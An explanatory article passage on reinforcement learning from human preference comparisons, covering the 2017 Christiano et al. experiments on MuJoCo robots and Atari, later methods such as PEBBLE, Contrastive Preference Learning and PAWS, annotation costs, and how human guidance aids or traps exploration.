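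For the robots, the researchers used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far a single update can move the policy. For Atari, they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), which plays 16 copies of the game in parallel and updates the policy every five steps. They kept settings known to work for ordinary rewards and changed only TRPO's bonus for random actions. TRPO normally relies on its small updates to preserve enough exploration. Small updates may not be enough when the reward changes, because an agent that has already settled on behaviour an early predictor scored highly no longer tries the behaviour a later one would reward.

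An agent can also go wrong at the start, when the predictor is untrained and its rewards are noise. To reduce the risk of the agent irreversibly learning a bad policy on Atari, the system collects 500 comparisons of clips from a random policy and trains the predictor on them for 200 passes before the agent starts learning. On the robots, a quarter of all the comparisons are of clips from a random policy, collected at the start.

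After that, the system asks for fewer and fewer comparisons. On the robots, the rate after $T$ steps is proportional to

$$\frac{2\times 10^6}{T + 2\times 10^6}$$

so it falls to half after two million steps and to a quarter after six million. On Atari the constant is five million, and the rate reaches a tenth after 45 million. This schedule is a compromise. The agent needs a good predictor early, which argues for asking at once, but it keeps reaching situations that no earlier clip showed, which argues for saving some questions. Using up all the questions at the start and freezing the predictor worked badly. With human annotators, the schedule was only approximate, because the contractors worked at uneven rates.

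For Atari, the system also trains the predictor on only the latest 3,000 comparisons. By the end of a run with 5,500 comparisons, it has dropped the first 2,500, most of which showed play much worse than the agent's current level. This gives newer answers more influence, but the predictor may forget what it learned about early mistakes.

### Hiding the ends of episodes

Reinforcement learning usually divides experience into episodes, which end when the robot falls over or the player dies. As the Hopper example showed, these endings reveal part of the goal, so the researchers removed them. In the robot tasks, they replaced the ending with a penalty in the task's own reward, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons, like everything else. In the Atari games, the game still restarted after a death, but the agent received no signal that it had lost a life or that the game was over,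 so a run appeared to it as one continuous game that sometimes jumped back to the start.

Hiding the endings also removes a problem with the arbitrary zero point. An algorithm that is told an episode has ended counts all later reward as zero. The Atari agents used a discount factor of 0.99, so if the predictor's rewards for the agent's current play averaged 0.05 per step, the future would be worth 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5, and dying would lose all of it. If the rewards averaged −0.05, dying would avoid a loss of 5. The agent could therefore learn to seek death or avoid it depending on a constant added to every reward, which no comparison can measure. When the endings are hidden, this constant adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so it doesn't affect which is best.

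### PEBBLE

Policy-gradient methods cope with a changing reward by throwing experience away, which makes them slow. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, found a way to keep it. Their agent uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, meaning that it can learn from actions taken under earlier versions of its policy. SAC stores every step in a replay buffer as a record of the state (the full observation), the action, the reward and the next state. It trains a network $Q$ to estimate the total future reward of an action by moving $Q(s_t,a_t)$ towards

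$$r_t + \gamma \bar V(s_{t+1})$$

where $\bar V$ is the network's own estimate of what the next state is worth. The policy then shifts towards actions with a high $Q$ while keeping some randomness.

With a learned reward, the stored $r_t$ comes from whichever version of the predictor was current when the step occurred. Old and new steps then train $Q$ on inconsistent rewards, which can make training unstable. PEBBLE solves this by replacing every reward in the buffer with the new predictor's output after each predictor update. This takes computation but no new behaviour or human judgments. Ibarz and colleagues had already done something similar in 2018 with an off-policy algorithm for Atari. Their buffer contained no rewards, and the system computed them from the stored screens when it needed them.

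PEBBLE's second change comes before the first question. A random policy mostly twitches, so early clips look alike and are hard to judge. PEBBLE's agent instead spends its first 10,000 steps exploring without any feedback, on a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

Here $s_t^{k}$ is the $k$-th nearest state to $s_t$ in the replay buffer. The reward is low in a familiar region, where the neighbours are close, and higher for a new posture, which is far from every stored state. The annotator therefore sees a variety of movements when the questions begin. The exploration data can later be relabelled and used to train the agent on the actual task.

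From then on, PEBBLE alternates between collecting answers and training the agent. On the walking and running tasks, it collects answers to 20 to 140 questions every 20,000 steps, refits an ensemble of three predictors with the Bradley-Terry loss, relabels the buffer and continues training. It passes the predictor's output through a function that limits the rewards to between −1 and 1.

Lee and colleagues used synthetic labels to compare PEBBLE with their own version of the 2017 method, updated with a newer policy-gradient algorithm, PPO. On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels did as well as SAC trained on the true reward. The 2017 method, with up to 2,100 labels, did worse than PPO trained on the true reward. Comparing each method with its own algorithm trained on the true reward is fairer than comparing the two methods' scores directly, because SAC generally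 learns from less experience than PPO whatever the reward. On six tasks with a simulated robot arm, such as opening a door or pressing a button, PEBBLE again matched SAC trained on the true reward, and it beat the 2017 method on every task.

The number of labels varied widely between tasks. At three to five seconds each, 1,400 labels would take a person one to two hours. Four of the arm tasks used 2,500 to 10,000 labels, and the two hardest, opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole, used 25,000 or 50,000. PEBBLE showed that the loop works on those two tasks, but a person would need 42 to 69 hours to give 50,000 labels.

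Lee and colleagues tested the two changes by adding them one at a time on a four-legged walking task. Relabelling improved performance considerably, and exploring first sped up learning and improved the final result. Exploring first also helped the 2017 method on two of the three walking and running tasks, so its benefit doesn't depend on relabelling.

The researchers also answered questions themselves. They used 50 answers to teach Hopper a backflip, compared with the 2017 team's 900, and 200 answers to teach a four-legged robot to wave a chosen front leg. As in 2017, the people answering had designed the system, and videos are the only evidence of how well the robots did.

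### What has overtaken PEBBLE

Researchers have improved on PEBBLE's results, but no single method has replaced it, and most of the newer ones keep its loop. *PB²* (2025) compares its method with PEBBLE and three successors, each of which changes one thing. RUNE has the agent explore where the predictors are uncertain, QPA queries people about behaviour close to the agent's current policy, and RIME handles wrong answers. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) builds on PEBBLE by adding a prior reward, for example one extracted from 50 demonstrations, so that the agent doesn't have to learn the whole task from comparisons. *SENIOR* (2025), whose method can run on top of PEBBLE, includes tests of four tasks on a physical robot.

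*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) poses a more direct challenge by changing both the question and the loss. It returns to ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Its method, R4, draws one clip from each rating class, adds up the predicted rewards of each clip and ranks the totals. The loss is the average squared difference between these ranks and the ratings. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the predictor ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.67. An ordinary ranking changes in jumps, which gives no useful gradient for training the network, so R4 uses a smoothed version that changes gradually with the predicted totals.

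R4 uses only the order of the ratings, so it avoids the problem that made exact scores worse than comparisons on the 2017 robots, where large rewards swamped small ones. Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 on six simulated walking, running and standing tasks using PEBBLE's SAC set-up. R4 learned significantly faster than PEBBLE, two of its successors and an older rating method on three tasks, and ended with significantly higher rewards on four. A rating requires one clip and a comparison requires two, so R4 needed half as many clips as the comparison methods for the same number of answers.

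A program gave the ratings in that test. In a separate study, eight people rated recorded clips, and R4 beat the older rating method. That study did not include PEBBLE. The people used from 4 to 12 rating classes, and often gave different ratings to clips that scored about the same on the task's own reward.

Other recent work keeps the Bradley-Terry loss and looks for cheaper labels. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a model that reads images and text does the comparing. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, reuse human answers from other tasks. Their system starts with 100 human comparisons on each of a few related tasks and learns a compact description of how the two clips in each pair differ. On a new task, it matches unlabelled pairs with old pairs that have similar descriptions, and lets the old answers vote on the new label. PEBBLE then trains on these borrowed labels,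 each with a weight $w_j$ in the loss:

$$-\sum_j w_j \log \hat P[\text{borrowed answer } j]$$

The weight is high if the votes agree and the new pair resembles the old ones. Like the 10% allowance of 2017, it limits the effect of wrong labels, but it is set separately for each pair, whereas the allowance is the same for every answer.

With no human answers on the new task, the system matched or beat preference learning that started from scratch with error-free labels for that task. Wang and colleagues attribute the wins to its predictor having already learned from the related tasks. Success fell by 5 to 15 percentage points when the old answers were about a different robot. PrefO2O therefore extends PEBBLE rather than replacing it, and it still depends on someone having judged similar tasks before.

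### Contrastive Preference Learning

All of these systems learn a reward and then run reinforcement learning on it, but Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) skip both steps in *Contrastive Preference Learning*. They think reinforcement learning adds needless instability, and they doubt that people's answers follow the sum of the rewards. Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. One clip shows a robot approaching the goal, another shows it walking away, and it doesn't reach the goal in either. Both sums are zero, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives each clip a 50% chance of being chosen, although a person would choose the first.

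They assume instead that people judge how close each action is to the best one available. This closeness is the advantage measured against the best possible policy, written $A^*(s,a)$. In the probability formula, the sum of $\gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t)$ replaces the sum of rewards.

They then use a known result about agents that receive a bonus for keeping their actions random. If $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus, the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

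$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The advantage is thus the logarithm of the probability that the best policy gives to the action, up to a factor. Substituting this into the formula leaves the policy as the only unknown, so the comparisons can train it directly. For a preferred clip $\sigma^+$ and a rejected clip $\sigma^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\exp\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+\exp\sum_{\sigma^-}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

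For example, suppose each clip has two steps, $\alpha = 1$, and there is no discounting. If the policy gives the preferred clip's actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the rejected clip's actions 0.2 and 0.1, the products are 0.20 and 0.02. The predicted chance that the person prefers the clip they chose is then 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02), or 91%. Training makes the preferred clip's actions more likely relative to the rejected clip's. The arbitrary constant disappears because the probabilities of all the actions in a situation must add up to 1, so they cannot all rise together.

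With a finite set of comparisons, many policies fit the answers equally well, and some of them favour actions that appear in no recording. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected clip's sum by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The loss then falls when the policy makes the recorded actions in both clips more likely by the same factor, which keeps the policy close to behaviour that somebody has judged.

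The experiments tested the method on six robot-arm tasks, using recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. The main comparison was with P-IQL, which learns a separate predictor and then applies reinforcement learning to the fixed recordings. With 10,000 comparisons, the new method did better than P-IQL on five of the six tasks when given the positions of the robot and objects as numbers, and about as well on most of them when given images. It was also simpler, training 2.1 million parameters in 10.2 hours on images, while P-IQL trained 9.6 million in 16.5 hours.

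Its lead was larger when a program compared every pair of clips, but 2,500 clips require about 3.1 million comparisons. Even a person who ranked the clips efficiently would need to make about 25,000.

Hejna and colleagues also used real human answers, 100 or 500 per dataset, on four sets of recordings of simulated walking and hopping robots. Their method had the best result by a wide margin on one set. On another it had the worst by a wide margin, scoring 48 against 72 and 77 for two methods with a separate predictor. Because they had so few answers, they first trained another model to predict people's choices between whole clips, and used it to label many more pairs. That model gives no reward for single steps, but the test with real people still used a separate predictor in the wider sense.

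The method learns only from fixed recordings, and the paper leaves collecting answers during training to future work. Direct Preference Optimization, a method for language models, is the special case of this method in which each clip is one step long and both clips start from the same situation.

### PAWS

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, keep a separate predictor but change how the policy uses it. They object that in both the 2017 system and PEBBLE, comparisons train the predictor to get the total reward over a clip right, but reinforcement learning uses its output for single steps. A five-step clip worth 5 might have five steps worth 1 each, or one step worth 5 and four worth nothing, and its comparison with another clip would come out the same.

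PAWS therefore uses only the sum. It trains a network $A_\phi$ on the comparisons to predict advantages, adds them up over each clip $\tau$, and trains the policy to imitate the recorded clips with weights

$$w(\tau) = \exp\!\left(\frac{A_\phi(\tau)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Every action in a clip receives the same weight. If three clips have sums of 2, 1 and 0 and $\lambda$ (here a different quantity from the one above) is 1, the weights are 7.4, 2.7 and 1. A smaller $\lambda$ concentrates the training on the best clips and a larger one spreads it out. The user doesn't set $\lambda$ directly but chooses how many clips should effectively count, using the formula

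$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

where $s_i$ is clip $i$'s share of the total weight. For the three clips in the example, this gives about 2. For the robot-arm tasks, the researchers set it to 10% of the data.

The table shows average success rates on ten simulated robot-arm tasks. The methods in the last two rows use the same kind of advantage network, but one derives the policy's weights from whole clips and the other from single steps.

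| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating all recordings equally | 46% | 57% |
| Contrastive Preference Learning | 43% | 68% |
| P-IQL | 49% | 71% |
| Preference Transformer, another method with a predictor | 50% | 74% |
| Advantage network, single steps | 40% | 67% |
| PAWS, whole clips | 51% | 78% |

The eleven-point gap between the last two rows at 500 comparisons is good evidence for the objection. The researchers also ran a test in which they trained the network on 64-step clips and shortened the clips only for the policy update. Success fell from 78% with 64-step clips to 64% with 8-step clips.

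The table also suggests that doing without a predictor hurts performance when answers are scarce. With 50 comparisons, Contrastive Preference Learning, which has no predictor, did worse than imitating all the recorded behavior, good and bad. It did better than P-IQL in the paper that introduced it, but with 10,000 comparisons and different recordings.

Ten people outside the research team also gave 50 answers each on two of the tasks, opening a door and pressing a button. PAWS opened the door in 86% of attempts, compared with 77% for the next best method and 56% for Contrastive Preference Learning. On the button task, its lead over the next best method was within the margin of error.

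The recordings suited PAWS because they came from four policies of different skill, so a clip was usually good or bad throughout, and using one weight for the whole clip lost little. Taranovic and colleagues argue that these recordings resemble those from human operators of varying ability, but expect single-step weights to do better where quality changes from one action to the next. They also tested PAWS only on fixed recordings. Weighting whole clips may have less of an advantage in a system that keeps collecting new comparisons, because a reward on the wrong step can lead to visibly odd behaviour, which the next comparisons can correct.

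## What the experiments on simulated robots and Atari games found

Christiano and colleagues ran most of their tests on tasks that already had a reward, so they could measure how much worse an agent does when it can't see that reward. They trained agents on human comparisons, on synthetic labels from a program, or directly on the true reward, and scored every agent by the true reward. They aimed only to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning, using far less information about the goal.

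The synthetic labels help find the cause of a failure. If an agent does badly even with error-free labels, either its predictor is poor or its learning algorithm can't use the predictor well. If it does badly only with human answers, the annotators probably made mistakes or wanted something the true reward doesn't measure.

The eight robot tasks run in a physics simulator called MuJoCo:

- Hopper, the two-legged Walker, Swimmer and Half-Cheetah (a flat running robot with one front and one hind leg) have to move to the right.
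- Ant, which has four legs, has to do the same while staying upright.
- Reacher is an arm that has to keep its tip near a target.
- In the last two tasks, a cart has to balance a pendulum or a double pendulum.

The researchers included the single pendulum for comparison, because it is about as complex as the tasks in earlier studies. All eight rewards are simple formulas in positions, distances and speeds, and most are weighted sums. The researchers acknowledged that a simpler predictor would have been enough for these tasks. The robot results are therefore weak evidence about whether comparisons can convey a complicated goal.

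The seven Atari games come from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced DQN, a network that learned to play from the screen image and the game's reward. Christiano and colleagues hid the score. They also blanked out the count of remaining enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in the racing game Enduro, because a predictor could have inferred the goal from either.

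Contractors gave the human answers on these tasks, except on Reacher and Half-Cheetah, where one of the paper's authors gave them because time was short.

### Robots: 700 labels and 1,400 labels

With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, though their training was less stable and their results varied more from run to run. Human labels ranged from half as useful as synthetic labels to equally useful, depending on the task. On Ant, human labels worked better than synthetic ones, apparently because people were told to prioritize standing upright when judging the robot.

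The curves for synthetic labels and for the true reward each average five runs, but each curve for human answers shows a single run, which is weak evidence of how much a human answer is worth. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), Matthew Rahtz, who rebuilt the system as a side project, describes how much luck a single run can involve. Rahtz had settings that worked on a very easy task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, but only one of three more runs with the same settings succeeded. The human results on the robots are more convincing together than separately, because eight single runs are unlikely to have all been lucky.

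With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This is odd, because the program computed every label from the true reward, and the labels contained only part of the information in it. A reviewer for NIPS 2017, which published the paper, called the result "highly unexpected" and asked for a more rigorous analysis.

The researchers suggested that the predictor spreads reward over the behaviour that leads up to success. Suppose Hopper earns true reward only while it moves forwards. A crouch just before a leap earns nothing, but it often appears in the same clip as the leap, and that clip tends to be preferred. Because the predictor is trained to match these preferences by adding up the reward for each step, it may give the crouch some reward too, so the agent learns sooner that crouching is useful. Rahtz's notes on the code describe something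 similar in Pong. The game gives a point only when the ball gets past a player, but a predictor trained on synthetic labels seemed to give a small reward whenever the agent hit the ball.

The reviewer did not find this explanation satisfying, and the conference version of the paper mentions two other possibilities. The predicted rewards had a different relative scale from the true ones, and the researchers had used a bonus for random actions when training on the predictor. Either difference could help an agent regardless of the labels. A fair test would train agents on the true reward with the same scaling and bonus, but the paper doesn't report one. Another reviewer suspected that people judge how promising a situation is as well as the reward in the clip. That might explain why agents trained on human answers sometimes did better than agents trained on the true reward. It can't explain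 why agents trained on synthetic labels also did, because the program that produced those labels only added up the reward in each clip.

### Atari: 5,500 human comparisons per game

The Atari games were harder. The table shows approximate scores with synthetic labels, which Ibarz and colleagues listed a year later for six of the seven games. The scores for random play and an expert human player come from the 2013 paper, where the expert had practised each game for about two hours.

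| Game | Random play | Expert player | 3,300 synthetic labels | 5,500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 354 | 7,456 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 31 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 0 | 368 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −3 | 20 | 20 |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 18,900 | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 28,010 | 800 | 1,200 |

On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough for agents to match or nearly match the performance of agents trained on the true reward. On Seaquest and Q\*bert, the agents eventually came close to that level but took longer. On Breakout and Space Invaders, they never reached it, although the Space Invaders agent often got past the first level.

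An agent trained from human judgments can score nearly as well as one trained with the true reward and still play poorly. In Seaquest, a submarine shoots enemies, rescues divers, and must surface before its air runs out. A score of 1,200 is close to what the same algorithm achieved with the true reward, but only about a twentieth of the expert's score.

The results with human answers again come from only one run per game, while the other curves average three. On most games, 5,500 human answers worked as well as 5,500 synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap: people make mistakes, different contractors on the same run may apply different standards, and contractors worked at uneven rates, so many answers could cover only a short stretch of the agent's development.

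Simple mistakes are probably not the main reason. Ibarz and colleagues found that their own annotators gave a wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time. When they added random errors to synthetic labels at the same rate, the agents did only slightly worse in most games. But the agents also learned from expert demonstrations, which may have made them less dependent on the labels.

Human answers and synthetic labels gave very different results on two games. In Enduro, the agent learned nothing from synthetic labels, but with human answers it played better than an agent trained on the true reward, because people gave credit for getting closer to the cars ahead. In Q\*bert, training on human answers failed.

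### Q\*bert and Breakout

In Q\*bert, the player finishes a level by hopping around a pyramid of cubes until all of them have changed colour. The agent trained on synthetic labels reached 13,000 points, so the predictor and the learning algorithm could handle the game. The agent trained on human answers never finished the first level. Something must have gone wrong with those answers, unless the run was unlucky.

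The researchers suspected that short clips of Q\*bert are confusing. Later work by Ibarz and colleagues only partly supports this. They used clips of the same length and also hired contractors, but their agent first learned from demonstrations. Human answers on Q\*bert worked about as well as synthetic labels. Over 25 steps, the output of the predictor trained on human answers did not reliably distinguish covering one tile from covering two. Added up over 1,000 steps, its output followed the game score well. Short clips therefore lose some detail, but people can still use them to teach an agent Q\*bert if it already plays reasonably well.

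The published accounts of Breakout seem to contradict each other. The player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The paper reports that the agent improved substantially and reached a score of 20, "or 50 with enough labels". Leike and colleagues wrote in DeepMind's announcement that "it failed to work at all" in "a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout". A day later, OpenAI published an animation of Breakout as an example of an agent that had learned from human feedback to anticipate rewards.

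The most likely explanation is that the paper's two scores come from synthetic labels, while DeepMind was describing the results with people. The paper's text gives no separate score for human answers on Breakout. A poor result with human answers is plausible, because they also did clearly worse than synthetic labels on this game in the follow-up study. Its annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. OpenAI's animation is compatible with a poor result, since a predictor can learn to expect a reward when the ball approaches without the agent becoming good at the game.

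The score of 20 is far above the 1.2 of random play and about two-thirds of the expert's 31, but DQN scored 168 in 2013 with access to the game's reward. The agent trained on synthetic labels did not play Breakout well, but "failed to work at all" is too harsh.

The learning algorithm also contributed to the low scores in the 2017 experiments. Ibarz and colleagues replaced the policy-gradient algorithm with a version of DQN and, without using demonstrations, reached about 100 on Breakout with 6,800 synthetic labels and 40 with 3,400. The score rose from 0 to about 1,600 on Enduro but fell from 10,000 to 3,000 on BeamRider. The choice of learning algorithm can therefore matter more than a few thousand extra labels, and a low score in the 2017 experiments does not necessarily show that comparisons are a poor way to teach that game.

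### Three behaviours without an existing reward

The method is meant for tasks that have no reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore also taught three new behaviours, with the same settings as before:

- Hopper learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. It lands upright and flips again, and does so consistently. According to OpenAI, the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience in the meantime.
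- Half-Cheetah learned to move forwards on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour.
- In Enduro, the agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play. It stayed almost exactly level for a substantial part of the time, but changes in the background confused it.

The Enduro result is the best evidence that the answers determined the goal. The game rewards overtaking, so an agent that had learned the game's own goal would have driven past the other cars. The backflip experiment did not contrast two goals in the same environment. Lee and colleagues later did so with other simulated robots, by training the same agent to wave different legs or to spin in opposite directions.

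No true reward exists for these behaviours, so the researchers described each goal in words, judged by eye how well the agent met it, and published videos. They did not report how often the flips ended on the foot, or how far the car drifted from its neighbours on average. They also gave the training answers for all three behaviours themselves. The videos show that the agents learned something close to the goal, so the method can work, but they do not show how reliable it is.

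Rahtz's reproduction provides some independent evidence. Rahtz trained an Enduro agent to stay alongside other cars in about two and a half hours. Rahtz spent the first hour making 500 comparisons of random driving and the next half hour training the predictor. The agent then learned for an hour while Rahtz kept making comparisons. Rahtz also added a time limit to the game so that the weather never changed, and this avoided the problem with backgrounds.

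This version left out several parts of the original system: the ensemble, the adjustable weight penalty, the falling rate of questions and the 10% allowance for random answers. It still worked, so none of them is essential for this task. Rahtz also raised the possibility that the predictor had only memorised which positions on the road are good, because the annotator in Enduro ends up judging almost every position the car can take. A task with more varied situations would better test whether the predictor can generalise.

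### The cost of human time

People judged only a small part of what the agents did, but the published figures differ. The abstract in the paper by Christiano and colleagues gives "less than 1%" of the agent's interactions with the environment, while the abstract on the conference's web page and DeepMind's announcement both give about 0.1%.

For the Atari games, the paper's own settings support the higher figure. An agent trained for 50 million steps, and 5,500 comparisons show 11,000 clips of 25 steps each, or 275,000 steps in all. That is 0.55% of the total. For the new behaviours, the share was larger:

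| Experiment | Shown to the annotator | Total experience | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari game, 5,500 comparisons | 275,000 steps | 50 million steps | 0.55% |
| Backflip, 900 comparisons | 45 minutes | 70 hours | 1.1% |
| Keeping level in Enduro, 1,300 comparisons | 65,000 steps | 4 million frames | at least 1.6% |

The last share would be higher if the 4 million frames are game frames, because the agent takes only one step for every four of them. Whether the share is 0.1% or 1% matters little for the main argument, since either is small enough for a person to handle. Watching all 50 million steps of an Atari run at 15 steps per second would take about 926 hours.

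A footnote in the longer version of the paper converts this into dollars. A rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card cost about $700 a month, and a training run took about a day, so the computing cost roughly $25 per run. Answering 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Having someone watch the whole run would cost about $6,700 at the same wage.

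The researchers concluded from this that reducing the number of comparisons was already yielding less and less. If human answers were free, the cost of an Atari run would fall from $61 to $25. That saving, though more than half, is tiny compared with what the predictor had already saved.

The estimate of $36 is somewhat low because it is based on 1,000 answers an hour. Ibarz and colleagues used 750 in their calculation, and Rahtz needed about an hour for 500. At those speeds, 5,000 answers would cost $48 or $72. The estimate also leaves out recruiting and instructing the contractors, and it covers only one successful run. Rahtz spent about $850 on computing over eight months, mostly on getting the system to work at all. A team that needed new human answers for every failed attempt would have to pay for them each time, which is a practical reason to develop such a system with synthetic labels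 first.

The conclusion also depends on what the agent is learning. Simulated experience is easy to generate, and a predictor for one Atari game only has to cover that game. Leike and colleagues' assessment of the number of comparisons needed was less favorable than the paper's. They wrote that the number per task would have to fall before the method could be applied to real-world problems.

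## Why a human guide can make exploration cheaper

Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) point out in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* that a reward determines which behaviour is best and also affects how the agent explores to find it.

Hopper's standard reward both defines the goal, which is to move forwards quickly, and guides the robot towards it. Even a small lurch forwards earns more than standing still, so the robot gets useful feedback on its first clumsy attempts. A reward of 1 for crossing a line 20 metres away, and 0 otherwise, would define almost the same goal. But a robot that moves its joints at random would never cross the line, so every attempt would score zero and the robot would have nothing to learn from. Researchers call such a reward sparse. Adding reward for progress, such as for each metre covered, is called reward shaping.

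### A maze with 20 junctions

A simple maze illustrates how much a human guide can reduce exploration. Every route passes through 20 junctions with two branches each, so the maze has $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 ends. One end is the goal, where the agent receives a reward of 1. It receives 0 everywhere else.

An agent that picks its branches at random needs 1,048,576 attempts on average to find the goal, or about 21 million turns. It would need about half as many if it never visited the same end twice. Each failure provides little information because it rules out only one of about a million ends. By the earlier formula for the information in an answer, an attempt yields about 0.00002 bits, while a person's answer can yield one bit.

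Now suppose a guide is watching. The agent tries both branches at the first junction, and the guide says which one brought it closer to the goal. The agent follows that branch to the next junction and tries both branches there. After 20 comparisons it reaches the goal. Even if it has to start from the entrance for every try, it makes only 420 turns, because trying both branches at the $k$-th junction takes $2k$ turns.

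This assumes that the agent can return to any junction it has already reached and that the guide always judges distance along the corridors correctly. Some simulators can restore an earlier situation, but a robot has to learn the way back. The guide may also judge a branch that runs just behind the goal's wall to be closer to the goal when it leads away from it.

If the guide is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that all 20 answers are right is only $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. The agent can ask several times at each junction and follow the majority:

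| Answers per junction | Comparisons in total | Chance that every turn is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12% |
| 3 | 60 | 57% |
| 5 | 100 | 84% |

This works only if the mistakes are independent. A guide who has misread the maze will give the same wrong answer five times.

The agent can also treat the answers as hints. Suppose it asks once per junction, and from then on takes the recommended branch with probability $q$ and the other branch with probability $1-q$. The average number of attempts it needs is

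$$\left(\frac{0.9}{q} + \frac{0.1}{1-q}\right)^{20}$$

This is lowest, about 12,000, at $q = 0.75$. That is a lot compared with 20 correct answers, but 87 times fewer than without a guide, and the agent always finds the goal eventually. An agent that obeyed every answer ($q = 1$) would never find it if a single answer was wrong.

### When annotators reward progress

In the 2017 system, annotators can guide exploration only through the reward, because the system turns all their answers into reward. This worked well in Enduro. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes, so a program that judges by score has few differences in score to compare. Human contractors also gave credit for closing in on the cars ahead, even though the instructions from Christiano and colleagues mentioned passing cars but not catching up with them.

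However, the contractors' guidance made up for a weakness of one algorithm and was not essential for learning the game. The agent trained on human answers did about as well as DQN does with the game's own reward, and the version of DQN that Ibarz and colleagues used learned the game from synthetic labels alone.

On Ant, the other task where human answers beat synthetic labels, the researchers supplied the shaping. They instructed annotators to judge first whether the robot was standing upright, then how high its centre was, and to use speed to the right only as a tie-breaker. The task's own reward also includes a bonus for staying upright, but Christiano and colleagues found it less useful. The result suggests that it can be easier to give a good hint in words than to choose the right numerical bonus, though it does not show that annotators would have thought of the hint themselves.

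Zhang and colleagues measured exploration directly in one of their games, where an agent searches a maze for treasure and sees only the parts it has been near. The agent receives 10 points for finding the treasure and loses 1 for every step. Their system, GUIDE, adds a human trainer's live score to this reward. After two minutes of feedback, the guided agents uncovered the maze faster than agents trained on the game's reward alone. The difference disappeared later in training, once both groups explored well. The guided agents came from the 15 of 50 trainers who scored highest on cognitive tests, so the average trainer may help less. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a follow-up, turns the live scores into preferences.

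### Montezuma's Revenge and the reward pits

Human guidance worked much less well in the Atari games that need the most exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get past ropes, ladders and enemies before scoring at all, and in Private Eye, a detective searches a town for clues. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents learning from comparisons alone made no progress in either game, even with 6,800 comparisons.

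That result is weak evidence about human guides, because a program supplied the comparisons. The program ranked clips by points scored, and early clips from these games mostly contain none, so most early pairs were ties. A guide like this in the maze would give no feedback until the agent had found the goal.

The tests with real people, in which the agents had also learned from demonstrations, are more relevant. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained on the contractors' answers did clearly worse than those trained on synthetic labels. The contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction, as a guide should. But this created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating fruitless behaviour.

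This probably happens because of how the system uses the answers. Suppose annotators like to see the agent approach a rope, and the predictor learns to give a reward of 0.1 per step near the rope. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying there forever is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. A key with a reward of 5 that takes another 100 steps to reach is worth only 5 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 1.8. The agent does best by staying at the rope, although the annotators only meant that it was making progress.

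Shaping avoids this trap if it pays for changes in progress. Let $\Phi(s)$ measure how far the agent has got in situation $s$, and let the extra reward at each step be the increase in $\Phi$. Without discounting, the extra rewards over a run of $T$ steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

An agent that walks forwards and back gains nothing, because it loses on the way back what it earned on the way out. The Atari predictor can't guarantee this. Its input is only the last four frames, so it can detect that the agent is moving towards the rope but not that the agent has already done so 50 times. If it rewards the approach more than it penalises the retreat, the agent can earn reward by going back and forth.

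Ibarz and colleagues point to an earlier finding by MacGlashan and colleagues that people are bad at shaping rewards. The experiment with the virtual dog fits this explanation. Its trainers praised the dog for doing better than usual, so their praise would be misleading if a network treated it as the fixed value of a situation.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. The game is also unusually sensitive to wrong answers, which significantly lowered the score at the contractors' usual error rate.

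### What demonstrations added

Ibarz and colleagues got agents to explore these games by showing them how an expert plays. An expert game tester recorded between three and nine episodes of each of nine games. Training then went as follows:

1. The agent learned to imitate the recordings.
2. It played on its own, and the annotator compared 500 pairs of clips from this play.
3. In some experiments, the system also paired each of these 1,000 clips with a random clip from the expert and automatically marked the expert's as better. This gave 1,000 extra comparisons without any human work.
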